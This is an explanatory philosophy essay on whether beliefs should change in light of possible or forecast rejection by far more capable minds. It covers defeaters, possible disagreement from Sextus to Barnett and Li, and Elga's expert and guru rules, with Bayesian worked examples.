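# How to respond to evidence that far more capable minds would reject your concepts and beliefs

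## What would it mean for a far more capable mind to reject what you think?

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. One of its questions concerns an agent who has some reason to think that much better minds would not accept its beliefs, or would not even use the concepts behind them. A concept is a way of sorting or describing things, such as "rock" or "simultaneous". Mild versions of this situation are common, as when a patient suspects that a specialist would reject her self-diagnosis. In the harder version, the other minds are so far ahead that the agent can neither consult them nor guess how they would describe things. Philosophers have worked on parts of this problem while asking how people should respond to disagreement, when they should defer to experts, and what happens to old concepts when a science changes.

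The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the harder version with a thought experiment. Humans learn to scan their brains, copy whatever matters for thought onto computers, and scale up the resulting digital minds until each one fills a warehouse-like building of 50 floors. Perhaps 10 million of these minds then work together for roughly 1,000 years to understand the world better. They have robots and sensors to gather any data they want. They work on physics, mathematics, literature, economics and philosophy, and on practices that nobody engages in today. Carlsmith wants a case in which everyone will admit that the other minds are better placed than we are, so that he can ask what deferring to them would involve. To defer to someone is to adopt their opinion, wholly or in part, because it is theirs.

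Carlsmith answers that people confuse two attitudes. In concrete deference, we keep our present concepts and expect more capable minds to answer questions we can already ask, such as what a minimum wage does to unemployment, which drugs work against cancer, how babies learn, and perhaps even which theory of well-being is true. In sublime deference, we expect them to think in terms we lack, about topics we cannot conceive of. Concrete deference resembles a student's attitude to a teacher, while Carlsmith compares sublime deference to a mouse's relation to Einstein.

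Some of what such minds know would simply add to what we know. We know about rocks, as cavemen did, but also about electrons and galaxies. Carlsmith expects such minds to revise some of our concepts as well. People in 1500 might have expected us to have found the best techniques of exorcism by now. Aristotle might have expected a mature theory of the "vegetative soul", his name for the power of nutrition and growth that plants share with animals. We can describe what they meant, and we could tell them a lot about illness and plants, but we no longer think in those terms. By contrast, we still talk about rocks, even though we now explain them in terms of particles.

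Carlsmith thinks we should defer in both ways, but not that everything we think is in doubt, since many of our concepts seem to work well. His doubts are mainly about philosophy. He is inclined to expect that many questions about animal consciousness and population ethics (which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people) will disappear or return in a very different form. His examples of exorcism and the vegetative soul show that concepts do get revised, but he picked them because they failed, so they don't show how often this happens.

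### Four kinds of rejection

To "reject" a belief can mean at least four things, and they ask quite different things of the believer.

A far more capable mind may judge that your belief is false. In an example from *Epistemic Defeaters* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), someone believes that a bowl labelled "sugar" contains sugar, then learns from the taste of their coffee that the bowl contained salt.

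The more capable mind may instead judge that your belief is unsupported, which leaves open whether the belief is true. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line and concludes that they are red. The superintendent then explains that red lamps light the line to make hairline cracks visible. The visitor has lost her reason for thinking the widgets are red, but they may still be red.

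A concept may also apply to nothing. A girl wonders how much the tooth fairy pays for a molar. Her brother tells her that there is no tooth fairy instead of correcting her guess, and she gives up everything she believed about the fairy's habits at once.

Finally, the question may be badly formed. A boy phones his grandmother abroad in the morning, hears that it is evening there, and asks which of them has the real time. Times of day exist, and both clocks are right. But his question leaves out the place, so neither "morning" nor "evening" answers it.

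Concrete deference prepares an agent to hear that a belief is false or unsupported, because the agent can keep the concepts in the question either way. It does not prepare an agent for cases like the tooth fairy or the phone call. The woman with the salty coffee has a replacement belief available, but the boy cannot correct his mistake by switching from one answer to the other. Rejecting a concept also does not settle what to do with it, since people may eliminate it or explain in other terms what it applied to.

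Epistemologists call a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief a defeater. The salty taste is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the belief is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* uses the red lamps as its example of an undercutting defeater, which breaks the link between a belief and its basis. The same article describes a no-reason defeater, with the example of Johnny, who believes that he will turn into a zombie immediately after he dies, looks for his reasons, finds none, and realises that nobody should hold such a belief without some. The scheme suits verdicts on beliefs better than verdicts on concepts. News that there is no tooth fairy rebuts the girl's belief about how much the fairy pays for a molar, but it also removes the point of working out a better figure.

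### What makes a mind more capable

Philosophers tend to list the factors that make one person better placed than another to judge a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight, including evidence, background knowledge, cognitive ability, time spent, distractions and biases. Together they determine how likely someone is to answer correctly, so one person may have a 90% chance and another 80%. Evidence and background knowledge are information, while most of the others affect judgement, which is how well a mind responds to the information it has. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) relies on this distinction for one of its rules of deference. Under that rule, an agent who treats an adviser as a "guru" believes what the adviser would believe if she also had the agent's extra evidence.

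The list has no separate entry for concepts. This hardly matters for ordinary disagreement, because if one person accepts a claim and another denies it, both must understand it, but it is a gap for the minds Carlsmith describes.

One person can have better information, judgement or concepts than another without being better in all three. Someone who has just opened the fridge knows best whether there is milk, and doesn't need special wisdom to know it. An experienced detective may see something in a colleague's file that the colleague missed, without having any new facts. And a mediocre biology student today has the concept of a gene, which Aristotle lacked even though he was a far better observer and reasoner.

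But an agent who lacks a concept can sometimes still understand the question. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of Judgment is a Question-Directed Attitude*, points out that someone without the concept of sulfur can understand the question of what the earth's core consists of, even though she cannot grasp one of the possible answers. This is a limited case of what philosophers call unawareness, in which an agent lacks the concepts needed even to state a possibility. Carlsmith gives a similar example. We know that we don't know why there is something rather than nothing, but this is unlike not knowing about the milk, and one suspects that the answer might need ideas we don't have.

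It matters which of the three an agent has in mind. If the superior minds know more, their dissent suggests that the agent is missing a fact, though its reasoning may have been faultless. If they judge better, their dissent suggests that the agent misread the evidence it had. Evidence of misreading is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well one has judged rather than the matter judged. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes a detective who concludes from fingerprints and testimony that John is the murderer, and then remembers that he himself hasn't slept for days. The detective's exhaustion bears on whether he has interpreted the clues correctly, not on what John did. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) notes that writers use the term both for evidence about whether one's ways of responding to evidence are reliable and for evidence about which opinions one's evidence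 supports.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains why many resist treating the detective's tiredness as an undercutting defeater like the red lamps. The factory visitor can still say that a red appearance normally supports "red", and that she responded to it properly before she heard about the lamps. The case is different for a pilot who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying so high that thin air may be impairing her reasoning even though she feels clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such sums right only half the time. If she takes this seriously, she must doubt whether the gauges and maps ever supported her conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether she should then become less confident that she has enough fuel, since the readings have not changed.

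Having better concepts is not quite the same as having more facts or reasoning better. An agent can reason well from every fact available to it and still classify those facts using concepts that a better mind would not use.

### Possibility, forecast and verdict

Henry is driving through a Wisconsin town full of papier-mâché barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and thinks, "There's a barn." His belief is true, and he has no reason to distrust his eyes. Yet he doesn't seem to know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case, from Alvin Goldman, to distinguish defeaters that are facts in the world from defeaters in the agent's own mind. The fake barns may prevent Henry from knowing that he sees a barn, but they don't make him unreasonable as long as he hasn't heard of them.

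Whatever Carlsmith's minds would discover about our beliefs stands to us roughly as the fake barns stand to Henry. It can make those beliefs unreasonable only if some evidence of it reaches us. To say how much a piece of evidence should matter, philosophers use credence, a degree of confidence in a claim that runs from 0 to 1. Bayes's rule tells an agent how to change its credence in a hypothesis H on learning evidence E:

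P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The new credence is the old one multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divided by the probability of the evidence overall. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a claim, and a mind that judges such claims correctly nine times in ten, whether they are true or false, says this one is false. The agent's new credence is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is 0.5.

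That agent has an actual verdict, but often the evidence is much weaker. The weakest is the bare possibility that a better mind would disagree. In *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, Barnett and Li describe a person who believes something and realises that a peer, a thinker as reliable as herself, could have believed the opposite. They think she clearly need not suspend judgement, because the same is true of almost any belief a fallible person holds. Carlsmith's story, taken on its own, provides only this weakest kind of evidence, although the minds in it are far more capable than peers.

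A forecast is stronger. The agent has grounds, from the history of inquiry or from known limits of its own mind, for thinking that better minds probably would reject something it accepts, even if none has done so yet. Barnett and Li develop an example, first sketched by Thomas Kelly, in which a tyrant who can foresee the future executes everyone who would have come to believe a certain claim. A thousand people die, and the thousand survivors all believe the opposite. No actual person disagrees with them, but survivors who know what the tyrant did still seem to have cause for worry, at least according to conciliationism, the view that learning of disagreement with minds as good as one's own should often lower one's confidence substantially. These survivors know which belief the dead would have held, whereas the fate of exorcism suggests at most that some of our present concepts will fail,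 not which ones.

In the strongest grade, a mind that the agent has reason to think more capable has actually considered the matter and rejected what the agent thinks. The philosopher David Christensen holds that merely possible disagreement reminds us only that we are fallible, whereas actual disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake. He also proposes a principle called Minimal Humility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as quite plausible. Suppose someone thinks casually about a claim for 10 minutes and accepts it, then learns that 1,000 people, most of them much smarter and better informed, have thought about it long and hard and have independently and unanimously decided that it is false. On Christensen's principle, she should no longer believe the claim and can reasonably disbelieve it. The principle applies only when the verdict is that the claim is false.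 If the 1,000 people had said that the question made no sense, she would not be agreeing with them by disbelieving the claim.

### Three ways to respond

Consider someone who believes that fish are conscious and who comes to suspect that Carlsmith's minds would treat "conscious" as we treat "vegetative soul".

She could revise now. She might adopt the opposite belief, but more often she would suspend judgement, which means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim while treating the question as open. Friedman thinks this state resembles curiosity and includes an interest in the answer. McGrath disagrees in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude*, arguing that a person can suspend judgement and give up inquiring at the same time. Both accounts require a question to leave open, so suspending judgement about fish does not quite address the worry that the question is a bad one.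 To address that worry, she would have to stop asking the question, and she has no better one to replace it.

She could keep the same belief, concept and confidence. The most uncompromising defence of this is the Right Reasons View, which holds that her evidence about fish settles what she should believe, however many of her superiors disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many find this unacceptable, but someone who faces only the bare possibility of such disagreement can carry on unchanged without accepting the view.

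Or she could keep believing that fish are conscious, and keep using the word "conscious", but with less confidence. She then has to decide what she is less confident of. She might lower her credence that fish are conscious from 0.9 to 0.7. Or she might keep it at 0.9 on the assumption that the question makes sense, and give that assumption its own credence, perhaps 0.8.

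## Does the mere possibility that a superior mind would disagree count against a belief?

An argument that nobody can answer today may have an answer that nobody has found yet. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, uses this possibility to reply to any theory he cannot refute. Sextus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), was a Pyrrhonian sceptic, someone who practises the skill of finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument. He tells his opponent that the theory of the opponent's school was already sound before its founder was born, although nobody could see it then. The opposite theory may likewise be sound now without anybody seeing it, so he concludes that we should not accept the opponent's theory yet.

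*The Pyrrhonian Argument from Possible Disagreement* (Machuca 2011) collects five passages in which Sextus argues from merely possible disagreement. In one, Sextus supposes that everyone agrees on who is the most intelligent person so far. He argues that someone more intelligent may be born later, and then someone more intelligent still, without end, and that we cannot tell whether these people will agree with one another. He concludes that we must always wait for the later and better judge, and never assent to the best one we have.

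On Machuca's reading, Sextus's argument rests only on the possibility of a better judge who disagrees. Machuca denies that the argument is a forecast based on how often people have been surprised before, because Sextus attacks induction elsewhere in the same work.

Scholars have complained that Sextus breaks his own rules here. A Pyrrhonist suspends judgement when two opposed arguments seem equally persuasive to him, but in these passages one of the two arguments is missing. Machuca replies that the sceptic does have a second argument, which is that someone might one day disagree. But that doesn't make the two arguments equally persuasive. Sextus could give the same reply to a proof in arithmetic and to a rumour about a neighbour, and the reply can hardly be exactly as persuasive as both. Machuca stresses that Sextus only reports how things strike him at the time. That keeps Sextus consistent,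 but it gives nobody else a reason to find the two sides equally persuasive.

### Why Descartes didn't mind what an angel might think

In 1641 Descartes's critics raised a similar worry, that it may be in our nature to be deceived very often, or even always, about the things that seem clearest to us (*Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, in modernised English, Caterus, Descartes and Mersenne 2006). Descartes answers that if a conviction is so firm that we could never have any reason to doubt it, we have everything we could reasonably want. He asks why we should care if someone suggests that what we perceive appears false to God or an angel, and so is false "absolutely speaking", since we neither believe this nor have the slightest suspicion of it.

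Very few convictions qualify. Descartes excludes anything even slightly obscure or confused, because obscurity is enough to make us doubt. He also excludes everything that depends on the senses, however clear it seems, because a man with jaundice sees snow as yellow as clearly as others see it as white. This leaves only perceptions of the intellect so simple that we can't think of them without believing them, such as "While I think I exist" and "What has been done can't be undone". We can't doubt these, because we would have to think of them to doubt them.

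While someone follows a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, she can't doubt the conclusion. She can doubt it later if she remembers the conclusion but has forgotten how the proof went. Descartes thinks she can then be certain only if she knows that God gave her a mind that tends towards the truth. This is a separate reply to the critics, and it depends on his proof that God exists.

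The first reply doesn't cover ordinary beliefs. The belief that there is milk in the fridge rests on the senses, and the belief that fish are conscious is obscure as well. We can doubt both, so we still need to know whether the possibility of an angel who disagrees gives us a reason to. Even for "While I think I exist", Descartes has explained only why we can't doubt it, and a belief that nobody can doubt might still be false. But his remark about suspicion applies more widely. Someone who makes up an angel that disagrees with us has not yet given us any grounds for suspecting that we are wrong.

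### From actual dissenters to possible ones

Modern philosophers came back to this question through the debate about disagreement. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), points out that whether anybody actually disagrees with you can depend on things that everyone would recognise as irrelevant to who is right. His example is the tyrant who executes the would-be dissenters. From there one can build an argument for a very general scepticism:

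1. Learning that a peer disagrees with you is often a reason to lower your confidence.
2. Whether any peer actually disagrees with you can be an accident that has nothing to do with who is right.
3. An accident of that kind should make no difference to your confidence.
4. So a peer who merely could have disagreed gives you as much reason to lower your confidence as a peer who does.
5. For almost any belief you hold, some peer could have disagreed.
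6. So you should lower your confidence in almost everything you believe.

The argument looks even stronger with superior minds in place of peers, since a superior mind's disagreement should count for more. It needs only one possible dissenter for each belief, not a single mind that rejects nearly everything we believe, which Donald Davidson thought impossible.

The mere possibility that a superior mind would disagree with a belief is no reason to lower your credence in it. Some possible superior mind rejects the claim that fish are conscious, and another rejects the claim that they are not. If the first were a reason to lower your credence in the claim, the second would be a reason to lower your credence in its negation. You cannot do both, because the two credences must add up to 1. Bayes's rule gives the same result. Some possible mind rejects the claim whether the claim is true or false,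 so the probability of that fact is 1 either way, and learning it leaves your credence unchanged.

Imagining a more impressive mind doesn't strengthen the objection. A mind much more reliable than yours can still be wrong, so it could reject a true claim. An infallible mind would reject a claim only if the claim were false, so saying that it might reject your belief adds nothing to what you already knew, that your belief might be false.

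A sceptic could reply that we should suspend judgement about both the claim and its negation. But some possible mind also rejects the claim that merely possible disagreement matters, so the sceptic would have to suspend judgement about that too. Sextus accepts this kind of result, and says that his sceptical formulas cancel themselves along with everything else. Anyone who doesn't want to accept it has to find the step in the argument that fails.

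### Kelly's two worlds

Kelly thinks the mistake is in the first step. He thinks that disagreement with a peer, actual or possible, is not itself a reason for doubt, and that we should worry instead about the quality of the reasons behind it. We don't become less confident just because an insane person might disagree with us. If a possible dissenter does worry us, it is because we can see that she would have good arguments, and then those arguments are our reason for doubt.

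Kelly's main example is Newcomb's Problem. You can take only a closed box, or you can also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. One-Boxers take only the closed box, and Two-Boxers take both. Kelly supposes that philosophers who know the arguments are about evenly split, and he imagines ways the split might disappear. Its disappearance would obviously matter if somebody had found a brilliant argument that converted one side, but not if a tyrant had persecuted the One-Boxers until none were left.

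In Kelly's last case, people have exactly the arguments we have, but everybody who has studied them happens to have become a One-Boxer. An intelligent student works through all the arguments in that world, and another does the same in ours. Kelly finds it extremely dubious that the two should reach different views, because they have the same arguments. The student in the unanimous world can also consider our world, where peers of hers defend taking both boxes.

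Kelly adds a real-life example. Hardly any philosophers sincerely believe that they don't know whether other people have minds, yet nobody treats the shortage of such sceptics as an objection to scepticism. Philosophers ask how good the sceptical arguments are. Kelly thinks that having defenders doesn't make the case for a view any stronger, but that real opponents are still useful because people have blind spots and tend to neglect the case for a view that nobody around them holds.

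But the two students may not have the same evidence about how good the arguments are. Kelly himself says that a reasonable person's response to evidence is a sign of what that evidence supports. If hundreds of careful people independently studied the arguments and all became One-Boxers, that would be a surprising coincidence unless the arguments for One-Boxing were better, or at least more appealing. The student who sees this agreement can weigh our divided world against it, but she could just as well imagine a world in which everybody takes both boxes. She needs a reason to consider one of these worlds and not the other.

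Kelly's reply also leaves room for deference to superior minds. His argument is about peers, and he agrees that you should give considerable weight to the opinion of someone with better information or judgement than yours. He compares another person's opinion to a driver's age. An insurance company charges teenagers more because teenagers as a group are reckless, but if it knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it could ignore his age. We often can't inspect a far more capable mind's reasons, so we would have to rely on its opinion, as the company relies on age when it knows nothing else about the driver. If we have only imagined the mind, we have neither its reasons nor an actual opinion to rely on.

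### How the dissenter came to your attention

Other philosophers accept the first step but deny that it leads to the fourth. Brandon Carey argued in 2011 that the main reason for taking actual disagreement seriously does not apply to merely possible disagreement. This fits David Christensen's point that only actual disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake.

It seems that the Evil Tyrant's survivors should worry, even though nobody actually disagrees with them. Barnett and Li want to explain why the survivors should worry while someone who merely realises that a peer could have disagreed should not, and they start with an example involving coins.

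A warehouse contains a million coins. Each has the same claim on one side and its negation on the other, and each is more likely to land with the true side up. You can flip each coin only once. Your coin lands on the claim, which is some evidence that it is true, and flipping more coins would give you better evidence. Suppose a tyrant vaporises every coin that is about to land on the negation. You see only coins that agree with yours, but if you know what the tyrant is doing, you should count the vaporised coins too. But if you pick up another coin and merely notice that it could land on the negation, you have learned nothing about how it will land.

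The coins can also mislead you when nobody destroys any. Suppose your friend Nina searches the warehouse for coins that landed on the negation and comes back with a list of a hundred. Her list is accurate, but she would have found a hundred whether the claim was true or false.

Barnett and Li conclude that what matters is how an opinion got into your sample. Leaving out their qualifications, the condition is:

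P(thinker rejects the claim | you selected this thinker) ≈ P(thinker rejects the claim)

The fact that your method picked out a certain thinker should give you no evidence about which side she is on. The sample doesn't have to be random, so you could use the hundred coins nearest the door, as long as nobody has sorted them.

This condition separates the cases correctly. A survivor who counts only living people has no chance of finding a believer, although half of the original 2,000 people would have come to believe the claim. He must include the dead to get a fair sample. But someone who starts from her own belief and then thinks of the opposite one is certain to find dissent, because she chose that belief for being the opposite of hers.

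The condition also rules out some actual disagreement as evidence against a belief. Suppose you and a million peers take a maths test. Question 17 has two possible answers, and each of you gets questions like it right 90% of the time. You ask your teacher whether anybody disagreed with your answer, and she gives you a list of 100 people who did. You shouldn't worry, because she could have filled the list whether you were right or wrong. About 100,000 people gave the other answer if you are right, and about 900,000 did if you are wrong. If you had instead asked the person in the next seat and she had disagreed, you would have had a reason to worry.

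Unlike coins, people influence one another. Barnett and Li reply that partial independence is enough. In their example, the first coin has a 75% chance of landing on the truth, and each later coin leans towards the result before it. Going with the majority still gives you an 85.5% chance of being right with three flips, and about 91% with five. But a thousand people who all copied one person would add very little to that person's opinion.

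Barnett and Li also mention an earlier proposal by Carey and Jonathan Matheson that possible disagreement counts when it is in some sense nearby, for instance when the consensus would have been different in many situations close to the actual one. The proposal fits the Evil Tyrant case well, but it requires a way of saying how close one possible situation is to another. Barnett and Li think they can avoid this question by relying on ordinary statistics.

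### A superior mind invented to disagree

Suppose someone imagines a far more capable mind in order to have it reject your belief. This mind is certain to reject it, because otherwise he would have imagined a different one. He has done what Nina did, except that she had to find real coins. The imagined rejection is therefore no evidence of how many such minds would reject the belief if they considered it.

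The mind's superiority matters a great deal once you have its actual opinion. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.9, and a mind that judges such claims correctly 99 times in 100, and doesn't share your sources of error, rejects it. Your new credence should be

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99)

which is about 0.08. But if you merely imagine this mind rejecting the claim, your credence should stay at 0.9. With that credence you already thought there was a 10% chance that the claim was false, and so a chance of about 11% that such a mind would reject it. You had allowed for the possibility before anybody mentioned it.

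Barnett and Li's condition is less helpful for working out how superior minds would in fact judge. In the warehouse, you know that the coins tend to land on the truth, and you can flip as many as you like. With peers, you have a rough idea of their reliability because you have an idea of your own. We have no comparable sample of minds that are far beyond us. Barnett and Li also assume that a thinker can only believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. We could add a fourth response for a mind that thought the question badly formed, but it would be harder to say how likely that response was.

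Imagining a clever opponent can still be useful. Students preparing for a debate do this, and sometimes they notice a flaw in their own case. They then have a reason to change their minds, but that reason is the flaw rather than the imagined disagreement.

### Philosophers who never were

Nathan Ballantyne has tried to find possible dissenters who are harder to dismiss. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports a talk in which Ballantyne pointed out that many people who chose other professions could have become philosophers, and that others did but died young. Ballantyne says that if a group of these people, who share your general methods, had studied your best arguments for some philosophical claim and told you what they thought, you would very likely have acquired a defeater for your belief. If so, you should take seriously the possibility that some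 of your philosophical beliefs are not rational.

Ballantyne chooses these people because they could have been philosophers and share your methods, not because they disagree with you, which is why the superior mind was invented. He then makes a claim about what they would have found, so he doesn't obviously cherry-pick. His argument depends on whether they really would "very likely" have found something.

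According to Pigliucci, Ballantyne considered several objections. One is that the hypothetical thinkers might have found no defeaters for our beliefs, and he replied that we should be imaginative. Another is that they might have agreed with us because they share our methods, but he doubted that shared methods would guarantee agreement. A third is that those who attacked a belief and those who defended it might cancel each other out. He answered with a case in which two sources make conflicting claims about what would have happened. Finally, someone might have a conclusive argument for her belief, but he said she also needs reasons to think the argument is conclusive.

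The first of these replies is the weakest. We can imagine philosophers who refute our arguments, but we can also imagine philosophers who try for 50 years and fail. To support "very likely", we would need a record of what happens when new philosophers study old arguments. If they usually find serious problems that their predecessors missed, we have reason to expect that people who never got the chance would have found some too. The claim then resembles the argument in the philosophy of science that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later replaced their own. It would have to be made separately for each subject. Pigliucci notes that observation limits physicists' theories much more tightly than philosophers', so someone who is confident that physics couldn't do without quarks has better grounds for confidence than a philosopher who is sure that nobody could have answered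 her.

Pigliucci's own objection was "so what?" Counterfactual philosophers don't exist, so we can't ask for their arguments and can only keep answering the objections that real people make. This is sensible advice about how to do philosophy, but it doesn't settle how confident we should be in our beliefs. The tyrant's survivors can't consult the dead either, and they still have a reason to doubt. Pigliucci says that Ballantyne seemed to want an argument for humility that stops short of scepticism.

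### Evidence you know about but haven't seen

After writing about people who might have existed, Ballantyne turned to existing evidence that we have not examined. In his example, Sammy studied free will in graduate school and came to think that it is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. Years later, she walks past several dozen library books on the question that she has not read, some of which argue against her view. Nobody has refuted her and she remembers her reasons, but it seems harder for her to be sure now that she has seen the books.

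In one argument based on cases like this, Ballantyne claims that Sammy has evidence that a defeater exists relative to some body of evidence, and that this counts against her belief whatever her own evidence is. The philosopher Milburn replies that this is far too weak. A belief can look bad judged by a one-sided selection of books but good judged by all of them. Someone who knows little economics may give up a belief about government deficits after reading one article and give up the opposite belief after reading another. It doesn't follow that nobody can have good evidence about deficits.

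Ballantyne also argues that if you have reason to think you have very likely missed a defeater, you already have a defeater. That seems right, but the books alone don't show that Sammy has very likely missed one. Milburn gives the example of Isa, a specialist in the history of philosophy who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. She knows she has read almost none of the medical research, but she has no reason to think it very likely contains something that would undermine her belief. The effect of unread evidence on a belief depends on what that evidence probably shows, and most people have a fair idea what the research on smoking shows.

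Milburn still thinks there is a real problem here, and he argues from what he calls "respectable counter-evidence". His opening case suggests what this might add. Pat, who is 16, reads the psychologist B. F. Skinner on behaviourism and is convinced after months of looking for flaws. Then she hears that Noam Chomsky attacked the theory and persuaded some psychologists and linguists. Pat hasn't read Chomsky, but she knows that his arguments oppose behaviourism and have persuaded people who know the subject, whereas Isa knows only that there is a lot she hasn't read. Pat should therefore be more worried than Isa, though Pat might reasonably ask how many experts read Chomsky and stayed behaviourists.

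Repeating a small doubt doesn't make it a larger one. If you have already lowered your confidence a little because you lack most of the evidence, noticing that you still lack it is no reason to lower your confidence again. Milburn compares this to worrying about hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can make people irrational without their noticing. There is a tiny chance that you have it now, and you can allow for that once. But if you allowed for it again every time you thought of it, you would end up unsure that you were sitting in your office. Likewise, reminding yourself again that a superior mind might disagree gives you no new reason to doubt your belief.

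Philosophers disagree about whether evidence you have never heard of can make a belief unjustified, or can only prevent it from being knowledge, as the fake barns do with Henry's belief. Some use famous cases by Gilbert Harman to argue that it can make a belief unjustified. In the abstract of *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg objects that Harman himself thought of them as Gettier cases, in which a justified true belief falls short of knowledge.

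### What turns a possibility into evidence

A fact counts against a belief if the fact was more likely to occur if the belief is false than if it is true. This can happen without anyone expressing disagreement. Suppose a panel of excellent biologists, chosen without regard to their views, meets to decide whether fish are conscious. Its sponsor will publish the report if the panel says yes and withhold it if the panel says no. A year later, no report has appeared. A woman who believes that fish are conscious and knows the sponsor's policy should become less confident, even though she has heard none of the panel's arguments. The silence is much more likely if the panel said no, and the panel is more likely to have said no if fish are not conscious.

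She would learn much less from the silence if she didn't know the policy, since many reports come out late. She would learn nothing about fish if the sponsor had picked biologists who were certain to say no. And if she had only imagined the panel, she would have no silence to explain.

If a far more capable mind took the panel's place, she would need grounds for predicting how such minds would judge the question, and a reason to think they judge such questions well. She could rarely predict exactly what the better mind would say, so she would also have to decide how far to trust her prediction.

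## How much should a forecast of their verdict change your confidence?

A weather forecaster has more information about the weather than you do, and she is better at interpreting it. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, you should probably think so too. Elga would say that you are treating her as an expert. To put this generally, let P be your credences and P′ the credences that some other mind may turn out to have. You treat that mind as an expert if, for any claim H,

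P(H | the mind has P′) = P′(H)

The left side is your credence in H given that the mind has the credences P′, and the right side is the mind's credence in H.

Now suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this, and gives rain a 5% chance. Your credence should be higher than hers, but you shouldn't ignore her, because she still understands clouds better than you do. You should ask what she would think if she knew about the seeding. If she would then give rain a 70% chance, so should you. This is Elga's guru rule, which he writes as

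P(H | the mind has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is whatever information you have and the mind lacks. You trust both the information and the judgement of an expert, but only the judgement of a guru. You might treat a far more capable mind as a guru about what you had for breakfast, since it wasn't there. On whether fish are conscious, you probably know nothing relevant that it doesn't, and then the two rules give the same answer.

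You can't use either rule to identify who deserves this treatment. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, points out that "trust the experts" is a tautology if we define an expert as someone you can trust in this way.

### What a forecast commits you to

You can use the expert rule before you hear what the expert thinks. Suppose you have missed tonight's forecast, but you think the forecaster is equally likely to have given rain an 80% chance or a 20% chance. Your own credence should be 50%. By the laws of probability, your credence in H is the sum, over every P′ the mind might have, of

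P(the mind has P′) × P(H | the mind has P′)

Under the expert rule, you can replace the second factor with P′(H). Your credence must therefore equal the average of the credences the mind might have, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

Take the woman who believes that fish are conscious. Suppose her credence is 0.90, and she thinks that a far more capable mind would study the question and end up at either 0.99 or 0.01. If q is the chance that it ends up at 0.01, then

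0.99 × (1 − q) + 0.01 × q = 0.90

and q is about 0.09. She is committed to a 9% chance that the mind would reject her belief.

But if she really thinks there is a 40% chance of rejection, her credence should be 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.60.

Her forecast can matter even if the mind wouldn't end up so close to certainty. If her credence is 0.90, she can allow at most a 20% chance that the mind would end up at 0.5 or lower. Even if the mind became certain in the other 80% of cases that fish are conscious, its average credence would be at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

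The same calculation works for a whole set of beliefs. Someone who holds 100 philosophical beliefs, each with a credence of 0.90, should expect the mind to reject about nine of them. If she expects it to reject 40 but has no idea which, her credences should average about 0.60. Individual credences can differ, since she may have much better evidence for some than for others.

### Which number should change?

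Suppose the woman says that she is 90% sure that fish are conscious, and that there is a 40% chance that the mind would end up at 0.01. She can't keep both numbers if she treats the mind as an expert that will end up at 0.99 or 0.01, but the expert rule doesn't settle which one she should change. She could lower her credence to 0.60 or her forecast to 9%. She could also decide that the mind isn't an expert about consciousness, or that its rejections would be much milder than she thought. If she still treats it as an expert, keeping both 90% and 40% would require her to expect its credence to be about 0.77 when it rejects her belief, which means it would still think fish are probably conscious.

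How much she should change her confidence depends on where she got the numbers. If she reached 0.90 by studying fish brains for years, and 40% is a guess, she should mostly change the guess, because her evidence about fish is also evidence about what a good judge would conclude about them.

But perhaps she got the 40% from a record of how often better-informed people have overturned beliefs like hers. If that record is new evidence to her, her credence should fall. It needn't fall all the way to 0.60, because some of the beliefs in the record may have had weaker support than hers, which would make 40% too high a forecast for her belief. She might settle on a forecast of 25% and a credence of about 0.75.

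### Expecting to be wrong without knowing which way

A forecast of a large revision can also leave your credence unchanged. Suppose your credence in some claim is 0.6, and you think the mind is equally likely to end up at 0.55 or 0.65. The average is 0.6, so you have no reason to change. If you instead think the mind has a 60% chance of ending up at 0.99 and a 40% chance of 0.01, the average is still about 0.6.

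You would accept the same bets on the claim in both cases, but your credence is much less stable in the second. Learning the mind's opinion would move your credence by an expected 0.05 in the first case. In the second, your credence would rise by 0.39 or fall by 0.59, an average change of 0.47.

Someone can be confident that far better minds would greatly change her opinion about a question in population ethics and still have no reason to change it today, if she can't tell in which direction they would change it. If she expects that, on average, they would be less confident than she is, she should become less confident now.

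### When the better mind is your own future self

Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind in 1984, the Reflection Principle, under which you treat your future self as an expert. If you are certain that tomorrow you will give rain a 25% chance, you should give it a 25% chance today.

Van Fraassen argued for the principle with bets. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.9 today, and you are certain that it will be 0.6 tomorrow. Today you think 90 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, so you buy one. Tomorrow you will think the ticket is worth 60 cents, so you will sell it for that. You will lose 30 cents whether or not the claim is true. These bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

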